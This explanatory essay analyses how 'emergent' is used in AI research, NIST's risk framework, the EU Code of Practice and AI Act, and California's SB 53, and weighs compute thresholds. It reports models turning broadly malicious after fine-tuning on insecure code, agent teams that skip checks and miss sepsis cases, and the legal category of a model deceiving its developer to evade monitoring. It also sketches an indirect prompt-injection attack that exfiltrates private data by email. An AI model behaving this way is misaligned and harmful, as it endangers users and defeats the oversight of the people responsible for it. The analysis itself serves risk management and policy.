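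Training on harmless examples may be a less reliable cure for misalignment than it first looked. Wang and colleagues used about 200 such examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very quick recovery at first, but traced most of it to differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could repeatedly become misaligned again and recover.

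### Groups of agents

Combining finished models can also produce behaviour that nobody designed. Engineers have long called a system's properties emergent when its parts lack them. Groups of agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by running programs or sending messages, provide some clear cases.

In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine chose where to send a request. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was either the same for all nine agents in a group or different for each. The full set of 216 prompts was identical in both conditions. Agents running a model called Sol sent 160 requests to one option when the numbers matched and 158 when they differed. Yet none of the 24 groups with matching numbers completed all eight jobs, while nine of the groups with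 different numbers did. Testing the agents one at a time would have shown almost no difference between the conditions.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied whether a team of AI agents acts as safely as one agent running the same model. A project manager divided a software task among eight coders, who could not message one another. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445.

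The agents had to decide what to sacrifice, and teams were more willing than single agents to miss sepsis cases. Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview agents caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for two older or smaller ones. More capable models did not have larger gaps in every task. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

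Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Averaged over the models, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive. A Claude model labelled the behaviours after seeing how each run had turned out, so hindsight may have strengthened the link, although the model had to quote evidence for its labels. On the news task, the explanation worked consistently for only one of the five models.

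The most reliable remedy was to appoint one coder as safety lead and have the manager write a safety specification. Group chats and mutual review were not reliable. Each coder had largely done its assigned job, but nobody had been assigned to check the combined work.

The agents in that study shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent a different user to serve, and all the users drew on one limited resource. They compared these teams with a single agent that served everyone. The table gives results for two Claude models when team members could message one another.

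| Shared resource | Measure of success | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of finished fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

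Some of this is unsurprising, because the users' requests competed and the single agent saw all of them. But no user had asked for an agent that did nothing, and as groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, though the larger groups also faced different scenarios. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when the agents could not message one another. With stricter instructions about booking urgent patients, Opus 5 teams succeeded 95.3% of the time, more often than the single agent, so using several agents did not make poor results inevitable.

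### Hard cases

Suppose a provider trains a model on web pages and later finds that it plays chess. Nobody at the company had thought about chess, but the pages contained thousands of recorded games. Training rewarded the model for predicting the moves in those games, so it did train the model to play, whether or not anyone noticed. Rogers and Luccioni would call this skill "learned", and that seems right. The provider's surprise means at most that the company didn't predict the skill.

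It is harder to say whether a behaviour was designed when the training data contain related material but no direct examples. Web text has something relevant to almost every skill, so if related material counted as design, hardly any behaviour would be undesigned. Emergent misalignment counts as undesigned because, although GPT-4o's training data surely included many descriptions of villains, nobody had trained the model to behave like one after learning to write insecure code.

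Software bugs are also behaviour that nobody wanted. If a billing program adds tax twice because a programmer typed the same line twice, that is a mistake but not emergent behaviour, because someone specified it. Some bugs arise only when parts interact. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, personal assistants for several people arranged a shared order or booking, and one assistant could complete it before a colleague's message had reached its working context. In 94–99% of completed team runs, someone had sent the key request to the assistant that completed the order or booking, but that assistant had the request in context only 47–67% of the time.

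The failure fits the definition because each part did what its designers had specified and the problem came from the timing between them. The cause was also easy to address. When the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs met the request, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block. Such a failure is still emergent in this sense after its cause is found, because nobody had planned the interaction that produced it.

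Behaviour that a developer expects but does not want may or may not count as emergent. Domingues and colleagues do not count bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice as emergent misalignment, because the training taught it directly. They do count malicious answers about money or politics from the same model. Since 2025, anyone who fine-tunes a model on such data has had reason to expect those answers too, but they are still a side effect that the developer did not design.

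Someone could also use the same data to make a model broadly malicious on purpose. The wider misbehaviour would then be designed, even if the resulting model were identical to one that another developer had produced by accident. An investigator could not distinguish these cases by testing the two models, and would need records of what each developer was trying to do.

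## How risk standards use "emergent"

People who manage AI risks at work are more likely to come across "emergent" in a standard than in a research paper. One widely used standard is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework for organisations that develop, buy or use AI. The framework contains "emergent" ten times, eight in "emergent risks" and two in "emergent properties", but never defines it.

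NIST's framework does not define "emergent", so readers have to infer its meaning from context. The framework does define many other terms, often by borrowing from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its definitions of risk management, residual risk and reliability come from ISO documents, and its definition of an AI system draws partly on ISO/IEC 22989, a standard for AI terminology.

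### "Existing, unanticipated, and emergent" risks

The main part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's context and possible impacts, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers the response to risks. Each function breaks down into numbered outcomes. One of these, Measure 3.1, is that an organisation has the methods, staff and records to "regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks".

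If "emergent" means "newly arisen", it adds something to "unanticipated", which already covers "not predicted". A new risk may be widely expected. For example, a bank that identifies customers by voice could have foreseen years ahead that criminals would clone voices with AI. An unanticipated risk may also be old, since a hiring model might have marked down part-time workers from the day it launched without anyone noticing.

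Three other passages contrast "existing" with "emergent" risks, which supports the same reading. *Framing Risk* (NIST, 2023), the framework's first chapter, also says that NIST designed the framework "to address new risks as they emerge".

The rest of Measure 3.1 fits this reading less well. As an example of how to find these risks, NIST suggests looking at "intended and actual performance in deployed contexts". Comparing the two is a good way to find undesigned behaviour in one's own system, but a poor way to find a risk that starts outside it. The bank's voice check could perform exactly as intended until a criminal first tried it with a cloned voice. An organisation that relied on this comparison alone would miss many newly arisen risks.

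A risk described as newly arisen may have only just appeared, or it may have existed before anyone noticed it. The difference matters to anyone relying on last year's test results. Those results may have been right at the time if the risk is new, but if it was already there, the tests missed it and decisions based on them need to be reviewed.

The framework's wording on tracking emergent risks comes partly from outside comments. NIST's second draft stated that organisations "will want to" identify and track such risks. In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), five researchers doubted that this was accurate and suggested that organisations' risk management "will be enhanced by" doing so. The final framework uses their wording. The edit turned a prediction about what organisations want into advice, but it did not clarify what they should track.

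The researchers also commented on NIST's decision to narrow two outcomes in the draft from all identified risks to "the most significant risks", arguing that some lesser risks are cheap enough to be worth reducing. Under the final version, organisations start by measuring the most significant risks, document any risks they do not measure, and plan responses only to those they consider high priority. New risks are easy to overlook under such a rule because there is usually little evidence of how serious they are.

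### Emergent properties of models and systems

Appendix B of the framework lists risks that AI adds or increases compared with ordinary software. One is greater "difficulty in predicting failure modes for emergent properties of large-scale pre-trained models".

Here NIST describes how emergent properties fail as hard to predict, not whether they appear, so the line is not quite about a failed forecast. Reading "emergent" as "newly arisen" also makes little sense. By 2023, for example, researchers knew that large language models could learn a task from examples in a prompt, but a company relying on that ability still could not list in advance the prompts on which it would fail.

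NIST's use of "emergent" best fits the sense of undesigned behaviour. A programmer can use a function's specification to work out many of the ways it might fail, but an ability that arose in training has no specification. "Large-scale" may suggest abilities that only big models have, but NIST gives no sizes, cites no study for the line and does not mention a sudden jump.

The other use is in Appendix A, which lists testing tasks for each stage of a system's life. NIST puts "the detection of emergent properties and related impacts" under operation, alongside tracking incidents. For the model-building stage, it mentions validating and assessing the model but not emergent properties, so someone who followed the appendix literally would start looking for them only once the system was in use.

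Elsewhere, NIST does recommend safety tests before release. The draft had said "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe", and the Berkeley researchers objected that this could imply that testing can wait until after deployment. The final version refers to the system "to be deployed".

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's Generative AI Profile (2024), a companion to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks and suggests actions for managing them. It uses "emergent" twice, again without defining it.

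NIST suggests setting up processes for "identifying emergent GAI system risks" (GAI is generative AI), including by consulting outsiders. It lists this action under an outcome about risks that are hard to assess with current techniques, so "emergent" may mean either newly arisen or not yet measurable. NIST links the action to confabulation, its term for false content that a model presents confidently. Confabulation was already known in July 2024, and in the same document NIST calls it a natural result of how generative models are designed.

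The other use is clearer. NIST recommends checking training data for features, such as dialect, that could stand in for membership of a demographic group or "otherwise give rise to emergent bias". Suppose a lender leaves ethnicity out of its data, and its model learns to use the dialect of loan applications as a substitute. Nobody designed this bias, but it may have been present since the model was first trained, so the lender has to look for it by comparing outcomes between groups rather than by reading about new risks.

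The profile has no suggested actions for Measure 3.1. NIST explains that its working group focused on governance, the origin of content, testing before release and incident disclosure, and that it may add missing outcomes later. NIST also included only risks for which evidence already existed, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That is a reasonable way to write a standard, but it means the 12 risks reflect what people knew in mid-2024 and are not a guide to future risks.

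Neither document clearly uses "emergent" to mean a sudden jump with scale, or an apparent jump produced by scoring. NIST notes in the profile that risks may materialise "abruptly or across extended periods", but this refers to how quickly harm follows, for instance after someone spreads a fake image. NIST also advises organisations to plan, before they develop highly capable models, periodic tests of whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Of its suggestions, this one would do most to catch a sudden gain in ability, but NIST does not use the word "emergent" in it.

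The table sorts all 12 uses in the two documents.

| Where | Wording | Uses | Likeliest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework, passage on measuring risk | "Tracking emergent risks" and the advice that follows | 2 | Newly arisen |
| Framework, three separate passages | "existing and emergent risks" | 3 | Newly arisen |
| Framework, Measure 3.1 | "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks" | 1 | Newly arisen, though the suggested comparison would mainly reveal undesigned behaviour |
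| Framework, on regular testing and on the Manage function | "assessing and tracking emergent risks"; "assessing emergent risks" | 2 | Probably newly arisen, but the context does not settle it |
| Framework, Appendix A | "emergent properties" | 1 | Undesigned behaviour |
| Framework, Appendix B | "emergent properties" | 1 | Undesigned behaviour whose failures are hard to predict |
| Generative AI Profile | "emergent GAI system risks" | 1 | Newly arisen, or not yet measurable |
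| Generative AI Profile | "emergent bias" | 1 | Undesigned behaviour |

### Risk managers and systems engineers

The split between emergent risks and emergent properties probably reflects different usage in two professions. Risk managers use "emerge" in its everyday sense. One principle of ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard on which NIST drew, is that risks can emerge, change or disappear as an organisation's circumstances change. ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risks, builds on that standard.

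Systems engineers apply the nineteenth-century sense to machines. The International Council on Systems Engineering uses it to define a system as parts that together show behaviour or meaning that the individual parts do not. For example, an aircraft can fly, though none of its parts can fly alone.

In engineering, "emergent" covers more than undesigned behaviour, because it includes what engineers want from the assembled system as well as what they fear. An aircraft's flight, for example, is emergent in this sense, even though it is expected and designed.

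Under this view, engineers have to test the whole system even if every part passes its own tests. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a standard for the life cycle of engineered systems, has separate processes for making the parts, integrating them, verifying that the result meets its requirements and validating that it does what its users need.

NIST uses a verb for much the same idea, writing in the framework's summary that AI risks can "emerge from the interplay of technical aspects combined with societal factors", including who operates a system and how it interacts with other AI systems. Such risks are not necessarily new, and testing the model alone may not reveal them.

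### Watch lists and tests of the assembled system

An organisation needs a watch list for newly arisen risks and someone to review it. The framework covers most of what this requires: responsible staff, feedback from users, a procedure for responding to previously unknown risks, and periodic review at a frequency the organisation chooses. A useful entry on the list also records the evidence so far and what would change the assessment.

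NIST's treatment of chemical and biological weapons in the profile comes close to such an entry. In 2024 the agency cited research in which language models gave people planning biological attacks little more help than a search engine did. It recommended monitoring how well AI tools can help plan attacks and their access to relevant data and tools. The research is now more than two years old, so an organisation that copied the assessment without a review date could be relying on evidence about much weaker models.

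A risk should also be moved from the list of emerging risks to routine testing once it has been known for some time. In July 2024, NIST noted that language models could already find some software flaws and write code to exploit them. A year and a half later, the press release for the International AI Safety Report still presented AI discovery of software flaws as an emerging risk.

A watch list is little help in finding a property of the assembled system. For example, an assistant might combine a language model, a search tool that fetches documents and a tool that sends email. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document that the search tool is likely to fetch. When the tool retrieves it, the model follows the instructions and uses the email tool to send private data to the attacker. Both tools have worked as specified, and the model has followed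 instructions in its input, which is what makes it useful elsewhere.

NIST reports in the profile that security researchers have already used such attacks to steal proprietary data. To find the weakness before attackers do, a company has to test the parts together, with the permissions they will have when deployed and with hostile documents mixed in among harmless ones.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 components make 3 pairs and 10 make 45, not counting interactions among three or more. Nobody can test every combination in a large product, so it makes sense to start with complete tasks in which a mistake would do the most harm.

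The assembled system often includes people. NIST's example is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. Finding out how often doctors notice such errors requires a test with doctors, because testing the model alone can only show how often its summaries are wrong.

Watch lists and system tests cannot replace each other. In the sepsis experiment, no list of newly reported risks would have shown that teams of agents checked their programs less than single agents did. The bank could test its complete voice check every week with old recordings and still not learn that voice cloning had become cheap.

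### Voluntary status and the revision of the framework

OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in an AI policy database, lists the framework as non-binding, so organisations can choose which outcomes to adopt and how much risk to accept.

ISO standards are also voluntary, but auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management. A certified organisation has to show an auditor that its processes meet the standard's requirements, so it has less freedom than one that only says it follows a framework.

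An undefined word can cause trouble in a contract. Suppose a supplier promises to track emergent risks in line with Measure 3.1. The supplier may mean a quarterly review of incident reports, while the customer expects tests of the complete product. NIST's wording could support either reading. In the profile, NIST lists defining key terms consistently as one of its governance tools. The parties could avoid the dispute by writing the review or the tests into the contract.

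NIST may still define the word. In the profile it promised a glossary of terms for managing generative AI risks, and it expects to hold a formal review of the framework by 2028. A narrower revision is already in progress, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) on the agency's website. According to the notice, the White House told NIST in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST (2026) listed the same task in a March briefing.

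None of these instructions concerns the meaning of "emergent". Two of the framework's ten uses of the word could still be removed, because they appear in passages on how diverse teams help to identify "existing and emergent risks".

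## How legislation and codes handle emergence

One sentence in the EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes emergence something to test for. Under Measure 3.2 of the safety and security chapter, companies that sign the Code agree to include open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". In this kind of testing, testers explore what a model does and follow up anything odd.

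The glossary defines 35 terms but not "emergent". Its entries include ordinary words such as "appropriate" and "including", as well as "scaling law", which it defines as a systematic relationship between performance and a variable such as size, data or computing resources. Without a definition of "emergent", a signatory has to work out what its testers should look for from the sentence that uses the word.

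### The meaning of "emergent properties" in Measure 3.2

The sentence in Measure 3.2 makes little sense if "emergent" means appearing in a sudden jump. To show a jump, a provider has to compare a series of models that differ mainly in scale, but the measure is about testing the model being assessed. It would also be odd to limit a safety test to abilities that appear suddenly, because a model that can plan cyberattacks is equally dangerous if it gained that ability gradually. Treating emergence as a measurement effect fits the sentence no better, since open-ended testing often produces no score that the choice of metric could distort.

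"Emergent" could mean that forecasts failed to predict a property, but "unexpected behaviours" already covers surprises. The everyday sense of "newly arisen" adds little, because every property of a newly trained model is new.

Undesigned behaviour is the sense of "emergent" that fits best. Suppose a provider unknowingly fine-tunes a model on insecure code, and the model becomes broadly malicious, as GPT-4o did in the experiments on emergent misalignment. A fixed set of programming tasks might show only some bad code. A tester who asked the model for ways to make money would learn much more about its behaviour beyond programming.

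Measure 7.1 of the Code also gives testers a baseline for such behaviour, because it requires signatories to describe how they intend the model to operate, including the principles it should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. Behaviour that departs from this description, and that the training goals don't explain, is a good candidate for an emergent property. The comparison is less useful for skills, because the description covers how the model should behave and not everything it can do.

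Undesigned behaviour is a very broad category, but Measure 3.2 ties the testing to a particular systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks, so unplanned abilities unrelated to that risk would not matter. In recital (i), signatories also accept that they should interpret every measure in light of the aim to assess and reduce systemic risks. A provider could therefore hardly skip the testing on the ground that Schaeffer and colleagues had shown some emergent abilities to be a mirage.

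Signatories have a duty to look, so one that tests seriously but finds nothing has not broken it. Other parts of the Code describe what serious testing involves. Testers must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They need enough time (the Code gives 20 business days as an example) and suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures. These details probably affect what testers find more than any definition of "emergent" would.

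Signatories must make their evaluations reproducible, but open-ended testing, such as an expert's two weeks of improvised questions, is hard to repeat. A practical solution is to turn each important discovery into a fixed test that others can run.

### "Emerging" capabilities in recital (a)

In Recital (a), signatories recognise that they should keep their risk management up to date "in response to improving and emerging model capabilities". Here "emerging" most naturally means newly arisen, which is different from "emergent" in Measure 3.2. The emerging capabilities could be in any company's models, so a provider could learn of them from a competitor's announcement, but it has to test its own model to find an emergent property.

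"Emergent" and "emerging" are easy to mix up. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain-language summary on the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, changes Measure 3.2's "emergent properties" to "emerging properties". A compliance officer working from the summary could reasonably think the task is to track new developments in AI and assign it to someone who follows AI news.

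The summary also rewords Measure 4.1, which requires a safety margin when a provider judges whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for, among other uncertainties, "capability improvements after the time of assessment", which the summary changes to "post-assessment capability emergence". The original wording clearly covers a known skill that gets better, for example because users find better prompts. The new wording suggests a skill that was absent before, so a provider that followed it might set too small a margin for the more ordinary case of a known skill improving.

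### Where the words appear

The table covers the Code, key parts of the EU AI Act, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53.

| Text | Wording | Likeliest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, Measure 3.2 | "emergent properties" | Undesigned behaviour |
| Code, recital (a) | "improving and emerging model capabilities" | Newly arisen |
| Code, recital (e) | "emerging challenges and opportunities" | Newly arisen |
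| Code, Measure 5.1 | "other emerging safety mitigations" | Newly arisen |
| Code, Appendix 1.2 | A risk "may emerge at the frontier of model capabilities" | Newly arisen, and compatible with a jump |
| Code, Appendix 1.4 | Loss-of-control risks "may emerge from misalignment" and other causes | Mostly undesigned behaviour |
| Code, glossary | None of the three words | – |
| AI Act, definitions of AI system, provider, deployer, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk | None of the three words | – |
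| AI Act, recital 139 | "emerging risks" | Newly arisen |
| AI Act, recital 155 | Risks "emerging from AI systems which continue to 'learn'" after release | Undesigned behaviour |
| SB 53, findings | "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" | Newly arisen |
| SB 53, findings | "advanced capabilities emerge" | Newly arisen |
| SB 53, definitions of frontier model and catastrophic risk | None of the three words | – |

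Only Measure 3.2 uses the word in setting out a duty. The other uses explain why a rule exists, give examples, or describe where a risk comes from. Repeating the search in SB 53 will probably return false hits on "Emergency," because the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports of serious incidents.

The phrase in Appendix 1.2 comes closest to describing a sudden jump in ability. It says that a risk may grow with a model's capabilities or first appear in the most capable models. An ability that appeared suddenly would fit the second case, but so would one that improved slowly until it became useful to an attacker. The appendix also lists "high velocity" as a feature of some risks, but the term refers to how fast harm spreads, not how fast a model learns.

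In SB 53's findings, legislators wrote that incident reports would help the government respond if threatening capabilities "emerge" in frontier models. Reports come after something has gone wrong, so this part of the law is better suited to detecting new dangers than to predicting them.

### Capabilities compared with the best models

The term "emergent" plays little role in these laws, which use other concepts to determine which models they cover. The EU AI Act's central term is "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

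A model has high-impact capabilities if it reaches the frontier, whether it got there through many small improvements or one large one, and whether or not anyone expected it.

However, the word "recorded" makes the result depend on measurement. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, Opus 4.6 completed on average about 73% as many steps as Mythos Preview, but never finished the attack. A regulator that looked only at whether a model finished could conclude that it was far from the frontier shortly before a small improvement brought it to the frontier.

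The frontier also moves, so a model can fall behind it without becoming less capable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, gives scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 169.9, and Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, scores 179.4. A rival model that matched Fable 5 would have been at the frontier in June and nearly ten points behind it later in the year, but if it could help someone attack a power grid in June, it could still do so in December.

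An unreleased Anthropic model from November scores 186.3. Models like this probably do not set the standard, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. But Kaplan describes Anthropic's strongest internal model as already deployed inside the company, and it is less clear whether the exception covers everyday internal use. If such models did set the standard, no released Claude model would match it.

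Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm. The words "specific to" matter most here, because a risk that much weaker models also pose is hard to call specific to the strongest ones.

The law's test resembles Wei and colleagues' original definition of an emergent ability in that neither requires a sudden change. But the law compares models by capability rather than size, and it applies the test to risks rather than abilities.

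The Code covers undesigned behaviour through its list of possible sources of systemic risk. These include misalignment with human intent, "colluding" with other AI systems, and poor coordination with them. The teams of agents that missed sepsis cases would be an example of poor coordination. However, the chapter applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, so signatories have to consider only the reasonably foreseeable ways others might combine their models.

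### What a provider should have foreseen

The term "reasonably foreseeable" appears throughout EU product safety law and is the legal idea closest to emergence as a failed forecast. It concerns whether a competent provider should have foreseen the result with the information available at the time, while the scientific question is whether someone made a forecast that turned out wrong.

What a provider foresees can differ from what a competent provider would foresee. A provider that never considers misuse will be surprised by much that it should have foreseen, while a careful team might predict a danger that most competent providers would have missed.

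Published research also changes what providers can be expected to foresee. Several teams have published experiments on emergent misalignment, so a provider that trained a model on insecure code would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the risk.

Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". A provider therefore cannot treat behaviour as unforeseeable merely because it arose from the interaction of two systems that each worked as intended. The text cited here is *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act after the EU amended it in July 2026.

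Article 3(23) comes even closer to a recorded forecast. It defines a "substantial modification" partly as a change to a system after release that the provider had not "foreseen or planned" in its original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. That assessment serves as a dated record of what the provider expected. But the definition requires a change to the system, so discovering that an unchanged system can do something its provider never tested does not count as a substantial modification. Article 25 covers who becomes responsible after a modification.

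Signatories to the Code must forecast their models' capabilities. They define risk tiers by capability, then estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Suppose a provider puts a 90% chance on reaching its next cyber tier between March and December 2027, and a model reaches it in January. The forecast would have failed in the strict sense, and the European Commission's AI Office would have the evidence on file.

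Forecasting is a better way to detect surprises than asking providers whether a capability was emergent. The safety margin has to account for the accuracy of similar past assessments, so a provider whose models keep reaching tiers earlier than forecast ought to widen its margin. However, forecasts cover only the tiers that someone has defined.

SB 53 also limits its definition of catastrophic risk to what is foreseeable. The law defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One such kind is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

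Its list of critical safety incidents comes closer to covering undesigned behaviour. The list includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". A model that deceives the developer's staff during ordinary work may therefore be an incident the developer has to report, while the same deception in a test set up to look for it is not.

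### Compute thresholds in the EU and the United States

Because comparing every new model with the frontier would be slow, Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

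SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and has no comparable way to cover models below it. 机器之心 reports that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. SB 53's heaviest duties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that models generally become more capable as developers use more compute, much as loss falls along a scaling law. This assumption doesn't depend on any of the five meanings of emergence. If an important ability appeared abruptly at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, California's threshold would be too high to cover the first models that had it, and the EU's would require some models without it to undergo the same assessment as models with it.

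A compute threshold also helps a legislature cope with failed forecasts, because it can require a developer to look for new abilities without knowing which ones the next model will have. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* links rising compute to better performance through scaling laws, warns that dangerous capabilities "may emerge", and describes the threshold as a trigger that identifies which models need attention.

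The laws also have to specify which operations count. California's SB 53 counts operations used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act also mentions generating synthetic data, which is material a model produces for use in training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 4 × 10²⁵ to generate the training data. The EU total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. If California counted only the operations its law lists, its total would be 8 × 10²⁵, which is below its threshold.

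### How well compute stands in for ability

In December 2026, Anthropic released figures that weaken the case for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that many used considerably fewer. Kaplan says this is because better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. He also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

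backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, notes a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, so they are not low because they leave it out. Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on AI training, replies that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded SB 53's compute threshold. He considers 3 × 10²⁶ operations plausible for Fable 5. If so, SB 53 would cover Anthropic's largest models but miss some models trained with less compute that were also at the frontier when they came out.

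The problem grows as training becomes more efficient. If an ability needs C₀ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Suppose an ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations and efficiency triples every year. After one year a developer could reproduce it with 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold, and after a little over three years with 10²⁵. The tripling rate is an illustration, though Nesov estimates that new methods in 2026 improved efficiency about that much. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned that algorithmic progress could limit what governments can achieve by regulating compute.

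In early research on emergence, Wei and colleagues expected abilities to appear at smaller scales over time. It was therefore foreseeable that a fixed threshold would become a worse guide to ability, even if it was perfectly placed at first.

Growth in spending, by contrast, can bring more models above a fixed compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used 10²⁵ operations would reach 10²⁶ in about 20 months. The threshold can therefore cover more and more models while missing some that are just as capable.

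#### The defence of compute

Compute has advantages as a legal trigger. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that it correlates reasonably well with risk, that developers can measure it and know it before training, that outsiders can verify it, and that it is hard to get around. A benchmark score lacks several of these qualities, because it isn't available until the model exists and it depends on the prompts and tools the testers use.

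A developer planning a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations can work out from its hardware and schedule that the law will apply, and can hire testers months ahead. A law that applied only once a model proved dangerous would leave the developer no time to prepare.

Anthropic's figures mainly undermine the claim that compute tracks risk. They also weaken the claim that a compute threshold is hard to get around, because a developer can now build a frontier model below the threshold without trying to avoid the law. The arguments about measuring and verifying compute still hold, at least for large training runs.

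How serious this problem is depends on the law. In the EU, the compute threshold is a first filter, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. In California, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model below it is not a frontier model, whatever it can do. But SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes. It directs the department to prefer definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, and these qualities are two of the main arguments for using compute.

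Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to 机器之心. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that this threshold was about 100 times below the compute of leading models and would burden smaller developers, giving richer laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

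Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, weaken the first part of the objection. If leading models can use less than 10²⁶ operations, some use less than ten times the proposed threshold. The concern about smaller developers is more serious, but a lower compute threshold does not have to cover all of them. California already uses revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, and a legislature could lower the compute threshold while keeping the revenue threshold.

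#### Loss and capability scores as alternatives

Pachocki's proposal to base limits on pretraining loss would address part of the problem, because loss falls with better data and algorithms as well as with more compute. As 机器之心 summarises his case, a developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and a fall in loss may be a sign of emergent abilities that nobody has tested yet. However, loss does not show which abilities to expect.

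Kaplan objects that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). A limit set between the two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Compute thresholds at least include the compute used for reinforcement learning, though they don't account for how efficiently a developer uses it.

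Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make a model's loss look worse at almost no cost by changing the last stage of pretraining, since customers do not buy a model for its loss. Making a finished model look less capable, by contrast, would mean selling a worse product or lying about the results. He therefore wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

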